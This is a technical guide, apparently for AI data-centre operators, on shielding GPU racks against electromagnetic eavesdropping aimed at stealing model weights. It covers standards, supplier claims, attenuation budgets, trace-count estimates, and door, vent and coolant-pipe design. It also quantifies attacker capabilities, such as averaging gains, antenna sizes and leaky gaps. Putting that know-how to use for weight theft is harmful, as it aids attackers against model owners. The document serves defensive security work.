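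| Limit what equipment may emit | TEMPEST/1-92, NATO SDIP-27 | The equipment's signals stay below a limit |

Attenuation requirements differ in level and purpose. MIL-STD-188-125-1 sets requirements for keeping the electromagnetic pulse of a high-altitude nuclear explosion out of military sites. The table compares its values, as Krieger Specialty Products lists them, with three other sets of requirements.

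| Requirement | Magnetic field | Electric field | Plane wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA 94-106 | 20 dB at 1 kHz, rising to 100 dB at 1 MHz | 70 dB at 1 kHz, 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 100 dB from 100 MHz to 10 GHz |
| NSA 73-2A, for foil-lined rooms | 10 dB at 1 kHz, rising to 40 dB at 1 MHz | 50 dB from 10 kHz to 10 MHz | 50 dB from 100 MHz to 1 GHz |
| NAVFAC's TEMPEST guide, default values | 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 50 dB at 10 MHz | 60 dB from 1 kHz | 60 dB up to 18 GHz |
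| MIL-STD-188-125-1 | 20 dB at 10 kHz, rising to 70 dB at 20 MHz | Not listed | 80 dB from 20 MHz to 1 GHz |

A shield works in both directions, so an enclosure built against an electromagnetic pulse also weakens outgoing signals. But MIL-STD-188-125-1 only covers frequencies up to 1 GHz, and a rack that meets it could leak badly at the 2.5 and 5 GHz frequencies that researchers have used against GPUs. Military projects may also require more attenuation than the standard does. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) sets a default of 100 dB up to 1 GHz.

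NAVFAC's current military guide sets a 60 dB default for TEMPEST enclosures, 40 dB lower than most of the NSA curve, so US defence projects do not treat 100 dB as the only acceptable level for protection against eavesdropping. This doesn't show that 60 dB is enough for an AI rack, since the guide covers small, movable enclosures with a short service life, and designers can replace the default. NAVFAC tells them to first consult a CTTA, the government's emissions specialist, because they might otherwise install expensive protection they don't need or omit protection they do.

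**Measurement methods** specify where to put the antennas and how to calculate the result. Under IEEE 299, the owner chooses the test frequencies and the required attenuation. An enclosure described as "tested to IEEE 299" may therefore provide 100 dB of attenuation, provide only 30 dB, or have failed the test.

IEEE 299 applies to enclosures at least 2 metres across in their smallest dimension, which excludes racks. IEEE 299.1 covers enclosures with all their dimensions between 0.1 and 2 metres. A full-height rack can fall outside both standards, because it may be slightly over 2 metres tall but is much narrower. IEC 61587-3 was written for cabinets and the frames inside them, and EN 50147-1 for anechoic chambers, which engineers use for radio tests. An operator should agree on the method with the supplier before the test, because methods can give different results for the same rack.

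It is normal to take the requirement from one document and the test method from another, and the contract needs to name both. For example, *In Compliance* reports IEEE 299 measurements of a facility built to NSA 94-106.

**Emission limits** apply to the equipment that produces the signal, not to the rack or room around it.

An enclosure only subtracts from the signal that the equipment emits. In decibels:

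level outside = level without the enclosure − attenuation

Suppose a rack exactly meets NSA 94-106. The real emission limits are secret, so the table gives invented signal levels relative to a limit.

| Signal | Without the rack | Attenuation | With the rack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field at 1 kHz | 30 dB above the limit | 20 dB | 10 dB above | Fail |
| Magnetic field at 10 kHz | 40 dB above the limit | 56 dB | 16 dB below | Pass |
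| Plane wave at 1 GHz | 70 dB above the limit | 100 dB | 30 dB below | Pass |
| Stronger plane wave at 1 GHz | 110 dB above the limit | 100 dB | 10 dB above | Fail |

The "100 dB" rack fails in one case because it provides only 20 dB at that frequency, and in another because the signal is too strong. A computer with very weak emissions could meet the limit without a rack.

### How to read a supplier's claim

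The claim "meets TEMPEST" needs the most questioning, because TEMPEST is a subject, not a single test. The supplier might mean that a computer passed an emission test, that an empty rack reached a certain attenuation, or only that the product is suitable for secure buildings. For example, Fi-Foil's *RF Shield SCIF Barrier* page recommends a foil product for areas that require "a TEMPEST enclosure". That recommendation describes where a builder might use the foil but doesn't give the attenuation of the finished room.

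An empty rack processes no information, so it has no compromising emanations to test, and a supplier can certify only its attenuation. If the supplier tested the rack with computers inside, the result applies to those computers in that arrangement, and replacing the servers could change it. Similarly, when someone asked whether the 100 dB enclosure in the Air Force request met TEMPEST requirements, Gutmann replied that the request contained only a general shielding requirement.

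Other claims are more precise but can still mislead.

| Claim | What may be wrong | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| "Up to 100 dB" | This is the best result, perhaps at one frequency | The lowest reading at each frequency, for each type of field |
| "Average attenuation of 100 dB" | Strong readings can hide a leak | The same |
| "Tested to NSA 94-106" | The tester may have used the NSA's frequencies with a lower pass mark, as NAVFAC's guide allows | The pass mark and the results |
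| "Meets NSA specifications" | NSA 73-2A requires only 50 dB | The number of the specification |
| "Shielding material rated at 100 dB" | The test may have used a small, flat sample | Results for the finished rack with its doors, vents and filters |
| "Built to SCIF standards" | The rules for SCIFs set no level of attenuation | Measured attenuation |

A shielding material's attenuation can differ greatly from that of an enclosure built with it. One common material test, ASTM D4935, uses a sample only about 3 inches across, and Krieger Specialty Products considers its results questionable for whole enclosures because the test leaves out seams and overlaps. In Compliance reviewed a foil that SCIF designers often choose. The maker's data showed more than 100 dB between 100 MHz and about 1.5 GHz, and less above that, but the maker had tested a small sample under ideal conditions. In an actual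 SCIF, builders drive drywall screws through the foil.

In Compliance also compared measurements from two finished facilities. One followed NSA 94-106, and the other used the standard SCIF wall design with shielded doors, filters and treated vents added. Their attenuation differed by at least 55 dB on average and by up to 80 dB. The second facility had windows and needed only 10 to 30 dB, not 100 dB.

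A certificate can be just as uninformative. NAVFAC's 2026 TEMPEST guide asks suppliers to certify that their materials conform to MIL-HDBK-1195, *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (NAVFAC, 1988). But that handbook says in capital letters not to cite it in procurement documents. It was meant to help designers, so a certificate of conformity to it may not correspond to any definite test.

NAVFAC is stricter about performance. The supplier must test the units it delivers, unless the contract allows it to test a sample, and must hand over the measurements, not just a certificate. A private operator can adopt the same rule, along with one from NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), which requires the full attenuation while the filters carry current and the ventilation runs. Testing a rack only when it is empty and switched off does not show whether it reaches 100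 dB in operation.

The finished requirement may itself be sensitive. NAVFAC warns designers that stating a project's location together with its required attenuation could raise the document's classification. An eavesdropper who obtained the same two details about a private operator's site would learn where the valuable machines are and how much their signals have been weakened. Suppliers need the attenuation figures to quote a price, but most do not need the address or the names of the models the racks will hold.

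## Calculate how much attenuation a system needs

NSA 94-106 specifies how much attenuation an enclosure must provide, but an operator still has to work out whether its machines need that much. It can do this with an *attenuation budget*, which adds up, in decibels, everything that strengthens or weakens a signal between the machine and the eavesdropper's computer. Several of these figures are unknown for AI hardware, so the operator has to assume values for them and check how much each assumption changes the answer.

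### The attenuation budget

The aim is to keep the eavesdropper's *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) too low to be useful. The SNR is the power of the part of the signal that depends on the secret, divided by the power of the noise that obscures it. With everything in decibels:

SNR = emission + antenna gain + averaging gain − distance loss − wall loss − rack attenuation − background noise − receiver noise

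In *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), Kuhn used a similar formula, without the rack, to calculate how strong a computer's emissions can safely be. He considered the signals that drive a screen, assumed an eavesdropper 30 metres away at a quiet rural site, and required the signal to be no stronger than the noise (an SNR of at most 0 dB). The table starts from the background noise and adds or subtracts each of his figures. Field strength is in dBµV/m (decibels relative to a millionth of a volt per metre).

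| Quantity | Kuhn's figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 27 dBµV/m | 27 |
| Noise added by the receiver | +10 dB | 37 |
| Distance of 30 m instead of 1 m | +30 dB | 67 |
| One or two walls | +5 dB | 72 |
| Directional antenna | −16 dB | 56 |
| Averaging 32 repetitions | −15 dB | 41 |

The emission measured at 1 metre should therefore be no more than 41 dBµV/m. Civilian interference rules for office equipment allow about 61 dB more. Kuhn concluded that a shielded room with 60 dB of attenuation should be adequate for such equipment. If the eavesdropper could get within 0.3 metres, the room would need another 40 dB, for a total of 100 dB. This matches the NSA's figure, though the NSA may have reached it differently.

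Kuhn's totals don't carry over to AI machines. A model's weights stay fixed for weeks, so an attacker can average many more traces than Kuhn assumed. *Kraken* combined 2 million traces, and averaging that many gains up to 63 dB. Kuhn allowed 15 dB for a screen and thought it unlikely that other accidental emissions would benefit much more. However, a single weight affects only a tiny part of what a GPU emits, so the useful signal starts out much weaker.

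### Estimating each figure

Each kind of signal needs its own attenuation budget. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues found much stronger radiation at the frequency of the GPU's memory than at its core clock. They still tuned to the clock because they thought its signal was more likely to carry the fine detail that depends on the weights. A rack could therefore need more attenuation at one frequency to hide a model's architecture than at another to hide its weights.

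Gabrielson's *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities* suggests a quick estimate of the emission that takes the strongest signals in the equipment's interference test report and assumes they all carry secrets. Subtracting the permitted level gives the attenuation that distance and shielding must together provide. The official permitted levels are secret, so a private operator would have to derive one, as Kuhn did.

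**Distance** weakens the signal in the far field by 20 dB for each tenfold increase. *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals* (Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu, 2017) reports measurements of signals from a small test processor up to 3 metres away. Signals near 1 and 2.6 GHz closely followed the 20 dB rule. At 215 kHz, in the near field, the paper's model gives a loss of 40 to 60 dB for each tenfold increase. Buildings also change the rate of loss. Kuhn cites a model for offices that works out at 33 dB per tenfold increase, but only 18 dB along corridors, which guide the signal.

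**Walls** provide little attenuation. Kuhn cites 3.8 dB for a double plasterboard wall and 7 dB for 200 millimetres of concrete block. Steel bars inside concrete can help, but by Gabrielson's formula they provide none once the gaps exceed half a wavelength, which is about 6 centimetres at the 2,565 MHz used in *Kraken*. Kuhn allows only 5 dB for walls, a figure typical of the least protective tenth of buildings. He also notes that signal strength indoors can vary by 20 dB within a metre, so an eavesdropper can search for a good spot.

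**The receiver** leaves little room for improvement, since Gabrielson puts good receivers within 6 dB of the theoretical noise limit. There is more to gain from a better antenna. Ordinary test antennas provide 2 to 6 dB of gain, while Kuhn describes a group of six television-style antennas that would provide 16 dB at 350 MHz. The group is 1.3 metres across at its widest and would fit behind a window or inside a vehicle. Each doubling of the frequency adds 5 to 6 dB in the same space, which suggests about 30 dB at 2.6 GHz.

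### From signal-to-noise ratio to traces

Averaging lets an attacker use a signal far weaker than the noise. Adding N aligned traces multiplies the signal's voltage by N and therefore its power by N². Random noise partly cancels, so its power grows only by a factor of N. The SNR improves by N²/N, or N. If the attack works once the SNR reaches some threshold K, then:

N × SNR = K, so N = K / SNR

The number of traces an attacker needs is therefore inversely proportional to the SNR. If a rack cuts the SNR to a hundredth, the attacker needs a hundred times as many traces.

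Correlation analysis, the usual method for extracting weights, leads to the same rule. For the correct guess, the correlation between prediction and recording is at most:

r = √(SNR / (1 + SNR)) ≈ √SNR when the SNR is small

Wrong guesses also produce small correlations by chance, typically about 1/√N for N traces. The correct guess stands out when its correlation, √SNR, is several times larger than that. Making it k times larger takes k²/SNR traces. With an SNR of 1 in 10,000, the correct guess has a correlation of 0.01. Chance correlations are about as large after 10,000 traces, but after 250,000 they shrink to 0.002, one-fifth of the correct guess's correlation.

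The rule holds only for weak signals. De Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, in *Best Information is Most Successful* (2019), proved a minimum that applies to any attack, however clever, if the noise is random with a bell-shaped distribution. To recover a secret of n bits with near certainty, the attacker needs at least:

N ≥ n / (½ log₂(1 + SNR))

For an 8-bit weight, this gives:

| SNR | Minimum number of traces |
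|---|---|
| 20 dB | 3 |
| 0 dB | 16 |
| −20 dB | about 1,100 |
| −40 dB | about 111,000 |

Weakening a strong signal by 20 dB forces the attacker to collect only a few more traces, but once the signal is well below the noise, each further 20 dB multiplies the number of traces needed by a hundred. De Chérisey and colleagues compared a refined version of their minimum trace count with the results of a simple correlation attack on an encryption chip. The attack needed 1.2 to 2.3 times as many traces as they predicted, so the theory was a good guide in that case.

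*SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (2023) also found that, in a simulated AI accelerator, added noise eventually hid the correct weight and more traces improved the chance of finding it. *SCNIFFER* (2019), a study of automated probing, gives a steeper rule for correlation attacks, in which the number of traces needed is proportional to 1/SNR² rather than 1/SNR. The two rules agree if *SCNIFFER*'s SNR is a ratio of voltages, since power is proportional to voltage squared. For a defender, using 1/SNR with a ratio of powers is more cautious because it predicts that an attacker needs fewer traces.

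### The effect of 40, 60 and 100 dB

Suppose an attacker with an antenna about 1 metre from an unshielded machine needs 300,000 traces and can record 1,000 a second, so the attack takes five minutes. The table shows how long the same attack takes if the machine is in a shielded rack, assuming each decibel of attenuation lowers the SNR by one decibel.

| Effective attenuation | Traces needed | Recording time | Time if the attacker gains 20 dB |
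|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 40 dB | 3 billion | 35 days | 8 hours |
| 60 dB | 300 billion | 9.5 years | 35 days |
| 80 dB | 30 trillion | 950 years | 9.5 years |
| 100 dB | 3,000 trillion | 95,000 years | 950 years |

The 20 dB could come from a better antenna, or from a method of analysis that needs a hundredth of the traces. The most efficient analysis in *Kraken* needed about a tenth of the usual traces, which is equivalent to a gain of 10 dB. A gain of 20 dB shortens a month-long operation to one night if the system has 40 dB of shielding, but makes no practical difference if it has 100 dB.

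The starting figure of 300,000 traces favours the attacker. In *Kraken*, that many traces showed only that a weight affected the signal, and the attempt to recover weights from 1 metre used 2 million. Starting from 2 million would make every time in the table nearly seven times longer. The recording rate is an assumption, and if a machine produced 50 usable traces a second, the times would be 20 times longer. The times cover recording the traces but not the search for the weights afterwards.

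An operator can also work backwards from the time it wants to protect a model:

attenuation needed = 10 log₁₀(rate × time / traces without a rack) + attacker's gain − extra distance and wall loss

For three years at 1,000 traces a second, the first term is 55 dB, and allowing for a 20 dB gain raises the total to 75 dB. Doubling the protected time adds only 3 dB, so an operator doesn't need to know exactly how long the model will stay valuable. An error in the number of traces matters more, because each factor of ten changes the total by 10 dB.

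### When the machine's own noise dominates

These times depend on which kind of noise hides the signal. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) separates the noise in a recording into switching noise, from circuits doing unrelated work, and electronic noise. The rack weakens switching noise as much as the signal, because both come from inside the machine, but it doesn't weaken noise from the receiver and the surroundings, which are outside the rack.

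Let S be the power of the signal and M the power of the machine's own noise, both as received without a rack. Let R be the noise from the receiver and surroundings, and let a be the factor by which the rack reduces power. Then:

SNR = (S/a) / (M/a + R) = S / (M + aR)

While M is much larger than aR, the SNR stays close to S/M. The rack helps only once it has reduced both the signal and the machine's noise below R. The table repeats the example for a machine whose noise starts 40 dB above R, again with 300,000 traces needed without a rack.

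| Rack attenuation | Time if outside noise dominates | Time if the machine's noise starts 40 dB higher | Effective attenuation in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 35 days | 10 minutes | 3 dB |
| 60 dB | 9.5 years | 8 hours | 20 dB |
| 100 dB | 95,000 years | 9.5 years | 60 dB |

In the second case, the operator needs an extra 40 dB of attenuation to get the same protection. Distance has the same weakness, because it reduces the machine's noise along with the signal. A better antenna would not help the attacker while the machine's noise dominates.

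Some evidence suggests that outside noise matters at about 1 metre. In *Kraken*, moving the antenna from 100 to 25 centimetres improved the results, which would not have happened if the GPU's own noise had been the only limit. In *TEMPEST attacks against AES*, the security companies Fox-IT and Riscure reported recovering an encryption key in 50 seconds from 30 centimetres and in five minutes from 1 metre. The far-field rule predicts about nine minutes at 1 metre, so the agreement is only rough, and the two tests took place under different conditions. Neither paper shows which noise would dominate beside a rack of data-centre GPUs.

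The calculation also depends on neighbouring machines. Emissions from unshielded machines count as outside noise and help to hide a signal that leaks from a shielded rack. An operator that shields every rack in the hall loses the benefit of this noise.

### Access, alignment and other channels

The example also assumes that a receiver can record undiscovered for the 35 days needed to defeat 40 dB of attenuation. Storage would not be much of an obstacle, because 35 days of recording at *Kraken*'s sampling rate of 4 million samples a second, with four bytes a sample, would fill about 50 terabytes.

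Averaging works only if the attacker can line up the traces. *Far-field Correlation Electromagnetic Analysis attacks against AES in real world applications* explains that attackers need the exact time before an encryption or decryption starts. Horvath and colleagues had to deal with timing variations in their traces even though they controlled the computer. A weaker signal gives an outsider less to align with, so the number of traces needed may rise faster than 1/SNR. An operator can't rely on this, because a strong signal at another frequency might reveal the timing.

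The example assumes a single channel. Two equally good channels with independent noise would halve the number of traces needed. If an attacker could separate the signals of ten machines running the same model, they could collect ten times as many traces a second, a gain of 10 dB. A signal that escapes along a power cable needs a separate budget, because neither the distance rule nor the attenuation of the rack's walls applies to it.

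### Trading distance for shielding

A guarded radius of 100 metres weakens the signal an eavesdropper can receive by 40 dB compared with an antenna at 1 metre. A 60 dB rack inside that radius therefore protects about as well as a 100 dB rack that an eavesdropper can approach to 1 metre. For the model that needed 75 dB over three years, the guarded radius would reduce the attenuation needed from the rack to 35 dB.

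| Closest antenna | Loss compared with 1 m | Area of a guarded circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 dB | 0.03 hectares |
| 100 m | 40 dB | 3 hectares |
| 1,000 m | 60 dB | 314 hectares |

Each further 20 dB of attenuation from distance takes a hundred times as much land. The first 20 dB may cost nothing if the racks already stand 10 metres from the nearest wall that outsiders can reach. Going from 40 to 60 dB this way would be impractical at most sites, and better shielding would usually be cheaper.

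A more distant eavesdropper can also use a larger antenna. By the far-field formula, an antenna 1.3 metres across needs to be about 29 metres away to reach its full gain at 2,565 MHz. At 100 metres, an eavesdropper who replaced a 6 dB test antenna with a 30 dB one would recover 24 of the 40 dB. The operator should therefore pair each distance in its budget with the largest antenna someone could hide there.

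The guarded radius protects only against outsiders. If a cleaner leaves a small receiver behind the rack, the system loses all 40 dB that the radius provides but keeps the attenuation of the closed rack. An operator worried about insiders should calculate the budget for an antenna at the rack door and leave out any attenuation from the distance to the fence.

### Why nested shields may not add in full

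A rack and the shielded room around it can usually be expected to provide, at most, the sum of their separate attenuations in decibels. Gabrielson reproduces figures for shielded rooms at 1 GHz, from the catalogue of the manufacturer Lindgren, that show how far the real total can fall short of that sum.

| Construction | Copper mesh | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Single shield | 60 dB | 90 dB |
| Double shield, layers in electrical contact | 90 dB | 100 dB |
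| Double shield, layers isolated from each other | 120 dB | 120 dB |
| Twice the single shield | 120 dB | 180 dB |

The attenuations of the isolated copper layers added up in full. A second steel layer added only 10 dB when it touched the first, and 30 dB when it did not. The 120 dB in both columns may partly reflect the limits of the test equipment, because a signal that weak is hard to measure.

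Adding the attenuations of nested shields can overstate the total because the shields affect each other. Waves that pass through the inner shield reflect back and forth in the gap, and at some frequencies the reflections reinforce one another. If the shields are in electrical contact, currents can also pass directly from one to the other, so a rack bolted to the metal floor of a shielded room could lose attenuation.

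A path that bypasses both shields limits the total even more. Suppose a rack and a room each provide 60 dB, but a badly filtered cable runs through both and weakens the signal by only 80 dB. The powers that escape by the two routes add up:

total attenuation = −10 log₁₀(10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 80 dB

Improving the rack to 100 dB would leave the total at 80 dB. Until someone has measured the two shields together, a cautious budget would include the better shield's full attenuation plus only 10 dB for the other, the smallest gain in Gabrielson's table.

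### Measurements to replace the assumptions

An operator can measure most of the missing figures on its own equipment.

| Assumed figure | Measurement that would replace it |
|---|---|
| Strength of the useful signal | SNR of recordings made close to the machine, with known inputs, at each frequency of interest |
| Loss over distance | Received power at several distances, starting at a fixed reference point |
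| Machine's noise compared with outside noise | Noise at the same antenna with the machine busy, and then switched off |
| Wall loss | Strength of a test transmitter through the wall, compared with the same distance in the open |
| Recording rate | Number of usable passes a second under a normal workload |
| Closest antenna | Survey of every place outsiders can reach, including the rooms above and below |
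| Combined shielding | Strength of a test transmitter inside the closed rack, received outside the room |

For the SNR, de Chérisey and colleagues give a method that doesn't require a detailed model of the chip. The operator runs a set of known inputs many times and averages the recordings for each input. The variance between those averages, V₁, comes from the signal. The variance of all the individual recordings, V₂, comes from the signal and the noise together, so:

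SNR = V₁ / (V₂ − V₁)

If the operator records each input too few times, leftover noise in the averages will look like signal. For signals that depend on the weights, the operator can vary a weight in a test model instead of the input, as in *Kraken*'s leakage test.

A standard spectrum analyser will miss many of these signals because it can't average repeated traces. The operator can instead record the signals and average the recordings, using a timing signal taken directly from the machine to align them. Kuhn calculates that averaging 1,024 repetitions gains 30 dB. An eavesdropper has no such timing signal, so the resulting estimate of the attenuation needed is more likely to be too high than too low.

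*SCNIFFER* notes that measuring the SNR takes more traces than a simple leakage test, and more still as the signal weakens. It is therefore easier to measure close to the machine and extrapolate. Zajic and colleagues took their reference reading at 0.25 metres and used it to predict the power further away. The operator should confirm the prediction at one or two longer distances.

Once a sample rack is available, the operator can measure the SNR at the same antenna position with the servers outside the rack and then inside it with the door closed. The drop in decibels is the effective attenuation, which already accounts for the machine's own noise. If the signal disappears inside the rack, the test gives only a minimum value for the drop, and the operator needs more traces or a closer antenna to measure all of it.

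## Build the enclosure around a high-power AI rack

At most radio frequencies, a few millimetres of metal weaken a signal far more than any operator needs, so the hard part is shielding the openings for power, cooling and data. A modern AI rack draws hundreds of kilowatts, gives off the same amount as heat and exchanges data over more than a hundred cables. Nvidia's largest rack of 2026 produces about 227 kilowatts of heat. Only one of the shielded racks compared below has a published heat limit, which is 10 kilowatts.

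### What the metal contributes

In its 1988 handbook on shielded enclosures, NAVFAC expresses the attenuation of a metal sheet as a sum:

attenuation = R + A + C

R is the reflection loss at the two surfaces, A is the absorption inside the metal, and C corrects for waves that bounce back and forth within the sheet. NAVFAC ignores C once A exceeds about 10 dB.

Copper has a skin depth of 2.1 mm at 1 kHz and absorbs 8.7 dB per skin depth, so a 2 mm sheet absorbs only about 8 dB. At 1 GHz the skin depth is a thousand times smaller, and the same sheet absorbs more than 8,000 dB. The metal itself is a poor shield only against low-frequency magnetic fields.

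The table compares 2 mm sheets at 1 kHz, with a relative permeability of 200 for the steel.

| Metal | Skin depth | Absorption | Weight of 10 square metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2.1 mm | 8 dB | 180 kg |
| Aluminium | 2.7 mm | 6 dB | 54 kg |
| Steel | 0.36 mm | 49 dB | 160 kg |

Steel is worth the extra weight over aluminium only if the operator needs to block the lowest frequencies. At 300 kHz, where voltage regulators typically switch, 2 mm of aluminium already absorbs about 110 dB.

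A finished rack blocks less than an unbroken sheet of the same metal would. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026), the datasheet for an aluminium rack, lists 42 dB of attenuation against magnetic fields at 100 kHz. At that frequency, 2 mm of unbroken aluminium would absorb 65 dB. Thinner metal could explain part of the difference, but doors and seams probably account for much of it.

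### Gaps and slots

The length of a thin gap matters much more than its width. For a slot of length L and a wavelength λ, engineers use a rule of thumb:

attenuation in dB ≈ 20 log₁₀(λ / 2L)

The attenuation reaches zero when the slot is half a wavelength long. The table includes 2.565 GHz and 5 GHz, the two frequencies at which researchers have attacked GPUs from a distance.

| Frequency | Wavelength | 15 mm slot | 1.5 mm slot |
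|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 300 mm | 20 dB | 40 dB |
| 2.565 GHz | 117 mm | 12 dB | 32 dB |
| 5 GHz | 60 mm | 6 dB | 26 dB |
| 10 GHz | 30 mm | 0 dB | 20 dB |

A gap the length of a fingernail can therefore defeat a 100 dB rack's shielding at that spot. By this rule, even 60 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz would require slots no longer than 0.15 mm.

The rule assumes thin metal, so it underestimates the attenuation of an overlapping joint. If the two surfaces overlap by 15 mm, the 15 mm slot becomes a short tunnel, which adds about 27 dB of attenuation at frequencies well below 10 GHz but none at 10 GHz. Makers therefore combine deep overlaps with conductive gaskets that make contact every few millimetres.

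The front and rear doors of a full-height rack have about 10 metres of edge in total. If the metal of a door touched the frame only at latches 150 mm apart, each gap between latches would be half a wavelength long at 1 GHz, and the door would provide almost no attenuation at that frequency.

### Honeycomb vents

The cells of a honeycomb vent block radio waves below a *cut-off frequency* that depends on their width. NAVFAC gives this formula for a rectangular tube of depth L whose longer side is a:

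attenuation in dB = 27.3 × (L / a) × √(1 − (f / f꜀)²)

Here f is the signal's frequency and f꜀ the cut-off, which is about 150 GHz divided by a in millimetres. A 3 mm cell has a cut-off of 50 GHz. At low frequencies the square root is close to 1, so the depth needed for 100 dB is:

L = 100 × 3 / 27.3 = 11 mm

Wider cells need to be much deeper, particularly as their cut-off approaches the frequency of the signal.

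| Cell width | Cut-off | Depth for 100 dB at 10 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 50 GHz | 11 mm |
| 6 mm | 25 GHz | 24 mm |
| 12 mm | 12.5 GHz | 73 mm |
| 15 mm | 10 GHz | No depth is enough |

These depths are minimums. Thousands of cells leak side by side, so NAVFAC requires each one to exceed the attenuation of the whole enclosure.

An order that gives only the honeycomb's thickness doesn't determine its attenuation, which also depends on cell size. The purchaser on BidNet Direct specified a thickness of 16 mm, which by the formula provides about 145 dB with 3 mm cells but only 68 dB with quarter-inch cells. The formula doesn't hold for magnetic fields at a few kilohertz, because the cells' foil walls are much thinner than a skin depth.

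### How much power a current AI rack uses

Nvidia's main rack-scale product in 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a single machine. In its *DSX MaxLPS Overview*, Nvidia gives a planning figure of 227 kilowatts per rack at the highest power setting and advises operators to size each rack's power supply and cooling for that setting. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* uses the same figure for its cooling equipment.

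Smaller systems also use a lot of power. According to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, one eight-GPU Rubin server uses about 24 kilowatts in a case two rack units high.

The next generation of racks will need far more power, though estimates vary. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* describes a future Nvidia rack design, Kyber, that supports up to 600 kilowatts. Компьютерное Обозрение's *TrendForce* (2026) reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects racks with the coming Rubin Ultra chips to reach 1.3 megawatts. James's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), citing the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the reported delay to problems with a circuit board inside the rack. An operator ordering enclosures now should plan for 227 kilowatts but leave room in the building for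 larger power and coolant entries.

### Doors

Technicians need to reach the front and back of an AI rack to replace failed parts. Hashrate Index, a site that tracks the computing market, puts the time to swap one compute tray in a Vera Rubin rack at about five minutes. In a shielded rack, the open door exposes all 72 GPUs during the swap, not just those in the failed tray.

The operator can stop the protected model, or move it to another rack, before anyone opens the door. A switch on the door could enforce this by halting the workload automatically. But a five-minute repair then takes the whole rack out of service.

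Most shielded doors seal with rows of springy metal fingers. Gabrielson's *TEMPEST and RED/BLACK Mechanical Design* (1998), a chapter on protecting equipment from interception, reports that the fingers often break and need replacement, and that over-compressing a gasket greatly reduces its attenuation. NAVFAC cites Army research in which doors with a knife edge that slides between the fingers lost up to 15 dB of attenuation in four months of routine use. Doors with an inflatable seal performed best in NAVFAC's comparison and need no fingers, but typically take seven seconds or more to open.

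Those doors are for rooms. Enconnex (2024), in the manual for its DefenseShield cabinet, specifies a gasket of conductive fabric over foam, which it says does not oxidise or break as metal fingers do. NAVFAC requires doors on welded shielded rooms to survive 5,000 openings and closings. A rack door that staff open four times a day would reach that number in about three and a half years.

### Air

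Honeycomb resists airflow, and dust filters in front of it add to the resistance. Dell EMC, describing a shielded rack for testing mobile phones, explained that small, deep holes are good for shielding but bad for airflow. The rack used one large, continuous vent and four fans instead of many small vents.

The heat that air can carry away is approximately:

heat in watts ≈ 1,200 × airflow in cubic metres a second × temperature rise in °C

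Enconnex rates its cabinet at 10 kilowatts of heat for a 25-degree temperature rise. The cabinet's ten fans can each move 0.11 cubic metres of air a second when unobstructed, which together is enough to remove about 33 kilowatts with a rise of 25°C. If the rating is also in Celsius, it requires only about 30% of that airflow. The vents, dust filters and equipment presumably account for most of the difference, along with any safety margin.

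Cooling a 227-kilowatt rack with air would take 7.5 cubic metres of air a second. The front vents of the Enconnex cabinet cover about half a square metre, so the air would have to pass through them at about 15 metres a second. Air cooling is not practical at this power even without a shield. Lenovo Press lists only 35 to 45 kilowatts for ordinary racks with a water-cooled heat exchanger on the rear door.

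Liquid cooling makes shielding easier because most of the heat leaves through two pipes. *NVIDIA's Rubin servers ditch fans for liquid cooling* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin is the first of Nvidia's AI systems with no fans. Earlier designs cooled only selected chips with liquid and used air for the rest.

Some heat still reaches the air. Supermicro states that liquid captures at least 98% of the heat from its eight-GPU Rubin servers, nine of which fit in a rack. At 24 kilowatts per server, a full rack would still release up to about 4.3 kilowatts into the air. A sealed metal cabinet with 10 square metres of surface can shed only about 1 or 2 kilowatts if the air inside is 20°C warmer than the room. The rack therefore still needs modest honeycomb vents, or a small heat exchanger inside the shield that transfers the remaining heat to the coolant.

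### Coolant pipes

A metal coolant pipe that passes through the shield can leak signals as currents along its wall or as electromagnetic waves through the liquid inside.

The size of the pipes depends on how much heat the coolant has to remove. If the coolant is mostly water and warms by 10°C in the rack, removing 227 kilowatts takes about 5.4 litres of coolant a second. At a flow speed of 2 metres a second, the supply and return pipes each need an inner diameter of about 59 mm.

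An empty pipe of that size has a cut-off of about 3 GHz. Filling it with water at 45°C lowers the cut-off to about 0.35 GHz, because radio waves travel about eight and a half times more slowly in the water than in air and the cut-off falls in the same proportion. The GPU clock signal at 2.565 GHz could then travel along the pipe. Water absorbs part of the signal, especially at higher frequencies, but a buyer shouldn't assume it absorbs enough.

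The remedy is an insert that divides the pipe into narrow metal tubes, like a small honeycomb. NAVFAC advises that metal pipes wider than half an inch may need one to maintain attenuation at 10 GHz. Its formulas assume air, so the supplier has to correct them for the coolant. An insert 11 mm deep with 3 mm square cells would provide 100 dB in air at low frequencies. In water, it would provide about 90 dB at 2.565 GHz, and above roughly 6 GHz only absorption by the water would weaken the signal. The insert also restricts the flow, so the pumps have to work harder, and its narrow tubes clog more easily.

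The builder welds or brazes the pipe to the shield around its whole circumference to stop currents along the pipe wall. NAVFAC rejects clamped, threaded and gasketed joints here because their contact surfaces oxidise. For the insulating section just outside the shield, NAVFAC suggests PVC at ordinary temperatures and PVDF, a tougher plastic, for hotter liquids. PVDF is the safer choice for Nvidia's racks because they take in coolant at up to 45°C, so it might leave at 55°C, where PVC loses much of its pressure rating.

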